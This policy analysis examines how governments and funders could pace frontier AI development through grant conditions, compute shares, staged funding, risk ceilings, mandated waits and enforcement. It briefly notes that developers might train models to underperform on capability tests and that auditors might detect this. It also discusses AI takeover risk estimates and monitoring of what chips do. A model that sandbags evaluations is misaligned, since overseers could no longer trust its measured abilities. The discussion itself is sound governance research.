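The least demanding condition is that the money be spent only on narrow applications. A grant for software that reads scans can name the task and the data, and forbid the recipient from using chips bought with the grant for anything else. The public loses little from this restriction where narrow systems already work well. But if a university had planned to spend $2 million of its own on the software, it could then spend that money on research on general models.

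A funder could also require safety tests before anyone releases a model. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government's evaluators could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. For example, if companies finished 30 models a year and the evaluators had staff to test only 20, the other 10 would be released untested. A grant agreement should also say exactly which results count as a failure. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyberattacks, officials still have not settled the definition of a reportable incident.

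If a share of the budget is reserved for safety, recipients might relabel capability work as safety work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety computing. A company that used this computing for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. This is a clever rule for companies, but it would do little to prevent relabelling at universities, where researchers want to publish their results anyway.

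Staged funding is stricter. A government could divide a $400 million programme into four payments and withhold the next one if a model passes a set level of ability before it has passed the matching safety tests. The 2016 White House council asked for milestones of this kind but did not tie any money to them. Reviews would have to be frequent. If the length of task that models can complete grows tenfold a year, it grows about 1.8-fold between quarterly reviews. The EcoHealth dispute is also a reason to have someone other than the recipient run the tests. Developers might train a model to do badly on the ability tests, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks.

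### The 2026 proposals to slow development

A cap on the pace of AI development would apply to companies whether or not they take public money. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to IFP, a think tank. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown.

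About a week later the AI Futures Project published four options, which it called tentative.

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements to frontier models | All computing serves customers | Companies could prepare training data for later |
| Set minimum shares of computing | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Checking what the chips are doing |
| Let only older models help with AI research | Models must be at least 9 months old | Deciding what counts as AI research |
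| Cap the risk | At most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | Estimating the risk |

The project would start with the simplest options and move towards the risk cap, which it considers the best option if assessors are competent and companies can't pressure them. It warns that a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing are harder to abuse this way.

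The 1% figure comes from a worked example in which American rules cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% without letting China get ahead. Spread over three companies and 18 months, a 40% risk is roughly 1% per company per month. This is very high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times that rate, and an AI takeover would be far worse than a plane crash. A monthly cap also permits more total risk the longer development takes. Over 30 months, three companies at the 1% limit would have a combined risk of about 59%.

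In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a law with five parts. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block training or release.
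- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that advanced AI has large benefits, that developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

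The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate and supposes that AI might need six more model generations to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up if American development stopped, so the waits required by the law would use up all of that time. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because companies could keep using older models for research while they waited.

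### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that the leading companies were the frontier and didn't need anyone's permission to slow down. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also held the companies responsible for safety and opposed a moratorium.

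Amodei answers that voluntary restraint fails if a single company defects. The race models support this, but it is an argument for binding rules and doesn't mean that Anthropic should write them. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, accepts the need for regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI similarly says in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that no single laboratory or interest group should decide the pace of AI.

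Parts of the plan could help Anthropic. Large companies can afford tests and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, and the export controls Amodei wants would hold back Chinese rivals. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day he published the plan. Investors may have expected the rules to cost the company little, although share prices move for many reasons.

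Other parts fit the charge poorly. An industry that has captured its regulator usually wants one weak national law and protection from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says states should be free to pass stricter laws and companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply. Mowshowitz supports both positions. His worry that Anthropic's safety standards are far too low is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint.

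*Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model that was harmless today but likely to produce an uncontrollable successor next year might not count as an "imminent" risk. Legislators could keep the power to block models but write a threshold that covers this case.

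### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government that fears both AI and China may want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that development won't fall too far behind schedule. Gan works out when it can keep both promises. In his scenario, the combined hazard from three companies must stay below 4.9% a month, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so it may take at most 30.

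1. Without safety research, the final model has a hazard rate of 2.8 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 94%.
2. To reach the ceiling, safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
3. Even with all the laboratory's computing, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole task takes a little over 17 months.
4. With 30 months available, no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan assumes.

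At half the assumed productivity, the safety work alone would take 34 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises. If it kept the ceiling, the delay in Gan's simulations would be 25 months instead of 12, or 52 months at a quarter of the assumed productivity. If it fixed the shares of computing instead, development would finish on the planned date, but people would face more danger. The government has to choose its rule before it knows what the productivity will be.

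Gan finds a plan that keeps both promises as long as productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. For the first year, the laboratory stops improving its models and puts all its computing into safety. Its computing quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and put the rest into safety. At 69% of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the original full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

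The 13% understates the sacrifice, because customers get nothing for the first 30 months. Gan also assumes that computing keeps growing at its usual rate, which is hard to believe of a company with no customer revenue during that time. If the regulator could be sure of the full assumed productivity, a gentler plan would reduce five-year services by 4.1% and also leave a risk of 8%.

The main inputs are assumptions based on the AI Futures Project's worked example, and changing them changes the answer a good deal. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling stayed the same, the final model would need only about two halvings, and keeping both promises would become impossible only if research were less than about 21% as productive as assumed. But if early safety lessons lost half their value as models improved, the plan would need research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

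Gan also compares several rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works, setting each to use a year of delay.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Early pause, with the freed computing used for safety | 21 to 68 lower |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 15 to 71 lower |
| Older models only for AI research | 36 lower to 12 higher |
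| Risk ceiling | 74 lower to 24 higher |

Rules that move computing into safety research early lower the risk in every case. Requiring companies to use older models is less reliable because most of the resulting delay comes late in development, when the models already in use are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, since stronger models could help with safety research. Gan's results support that preference if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve, or if the danger continues after development ends.

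### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adjustable speed limit that doesn't require the government to know how people will learn about the danger. In each period, the government sets the limit at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information.

A government might allow a medical system in ten hospitals this year and in 100 next year if the results are good. A developer with private evidence of a fault can stay at ten hospitals, but one with private evidence that the system is safe still has to wait, so patients lose some benefit. In return, the public does at least as well as if the government had run the technology itself.

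Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among rules with such a guarantee, this is the only one the government would never later want to replace. Paying developers for reaching the limit could offer the same protection in the worst case. But the payment would tempt a developer who had discovered a problem to keep going, so the government would eventually want to withdraw it. A funder should therefore be wary of paying a bonus each time a model reaches a new level of ability. In a staged programme, paying for completed safety tests is safer, whether or not the recipient goes on to build a stronger model.

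The guarantee assumes that the government can see how far the technology has gone and impose an unlimited penalty on anyone who exceeds the limit. The government can count the hospitals that use a system, but it would have more trouble seeing what a company does with an unreleased model.

### A ban on superintelligence

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say the global ban they want should bind governments as well as companies. They compare it to the ban on chemical weapons and to nuclear arms treaties, which did not lead to totalitarianism. They also think enforcement is practical now, because building a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

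That last argument becomes weaker as the technology improves. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if chips and algorithms keep getting better, people might be able to do serious AI development on a laptop in ten years, so they would restrict those improvements too. Restricting algorithms would affect ordinary university computer science, not just the few companies that do huge training runs, so the ban could be more intrusive than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. Nuclear treaties have also failed to stop several countries from building weapons. The world has survived those failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not survive one secret superintelligence.

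A ministry can follow part of this proposal without a treaty by refusing to fund research on general training methods while still paying for mammogram software. However, companies and other countries could continue the research.

### What a funder can enforce

Congress may not pass any of these laws soon. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to regulate AI, but a public affairs professor whom Stanton interviewed expects Trump to veto whatever they pass. A funding agency can usually add conditions to its own grants without a new law.

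Whether a recipient obeys depends on what it stands to lose. Let B be the gain from breaking a condition, p the chance that the funder finds out, and G the value of the funding the recipient would then lose. For a recipient who cares only about money, the condition works if

p × G > B.

A university department that could gain $1 million by breaking the rules, but has a 20% chance of losing $20 million in grants if it does, faces an expected loss of $4 million and should comply. Even the certain loss of a $100 million grant would not deter a frontier company that could earn $1 billion by releasing a model a month early. The government could raise the amount at stake by excluding violators from all its AI contracts for several years. The 2025 virus order allows a similar exclusion from life-science grants. But companies are also donating computing to the Genesis Mission, so the government depends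 on them too in that programme.

The chance of finding out, p, varies with the condition.

| Condition | What the funder has to check |
|---|---|
| Narrow applications only | What the finished system does |
| A share for safety | Whether the work is really safety research |
| A wait before new models help with research | Which models the researchers use |
| A pause in frontier training | That no chips are training such models |
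| A risk ceiling | How likely a catastrophe is |

An agency can test a finished mammogram program itself. It needs people with access to a company's internal records to check which models the company's researchers use, and Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have such access. A risk ceiling is the hardest to check, because even an honest assessor with full access would have to estimate the risk, and experts' estimates of similar risks differ by a factor of ten or more.

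The government has the most control over computers it owns. It can see who is using a public data centre, limit the size of training runs, and stop a project that breaks its terms. The AI Futures Project recommends trying a safety share of 5–20% now so that officials can learn how to run one, and a public data centre would be an easy place to start. It would also be a good place to test tools, such as network monitoring devices, that let an inspector confirm what chips are doing without seeing a company's secrets. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to be enough for rules within one country, but thinks an agreement between the United States and China would need such hardware. Companies have little commercial reason to develop it, so developing it is a natural use for public research money.
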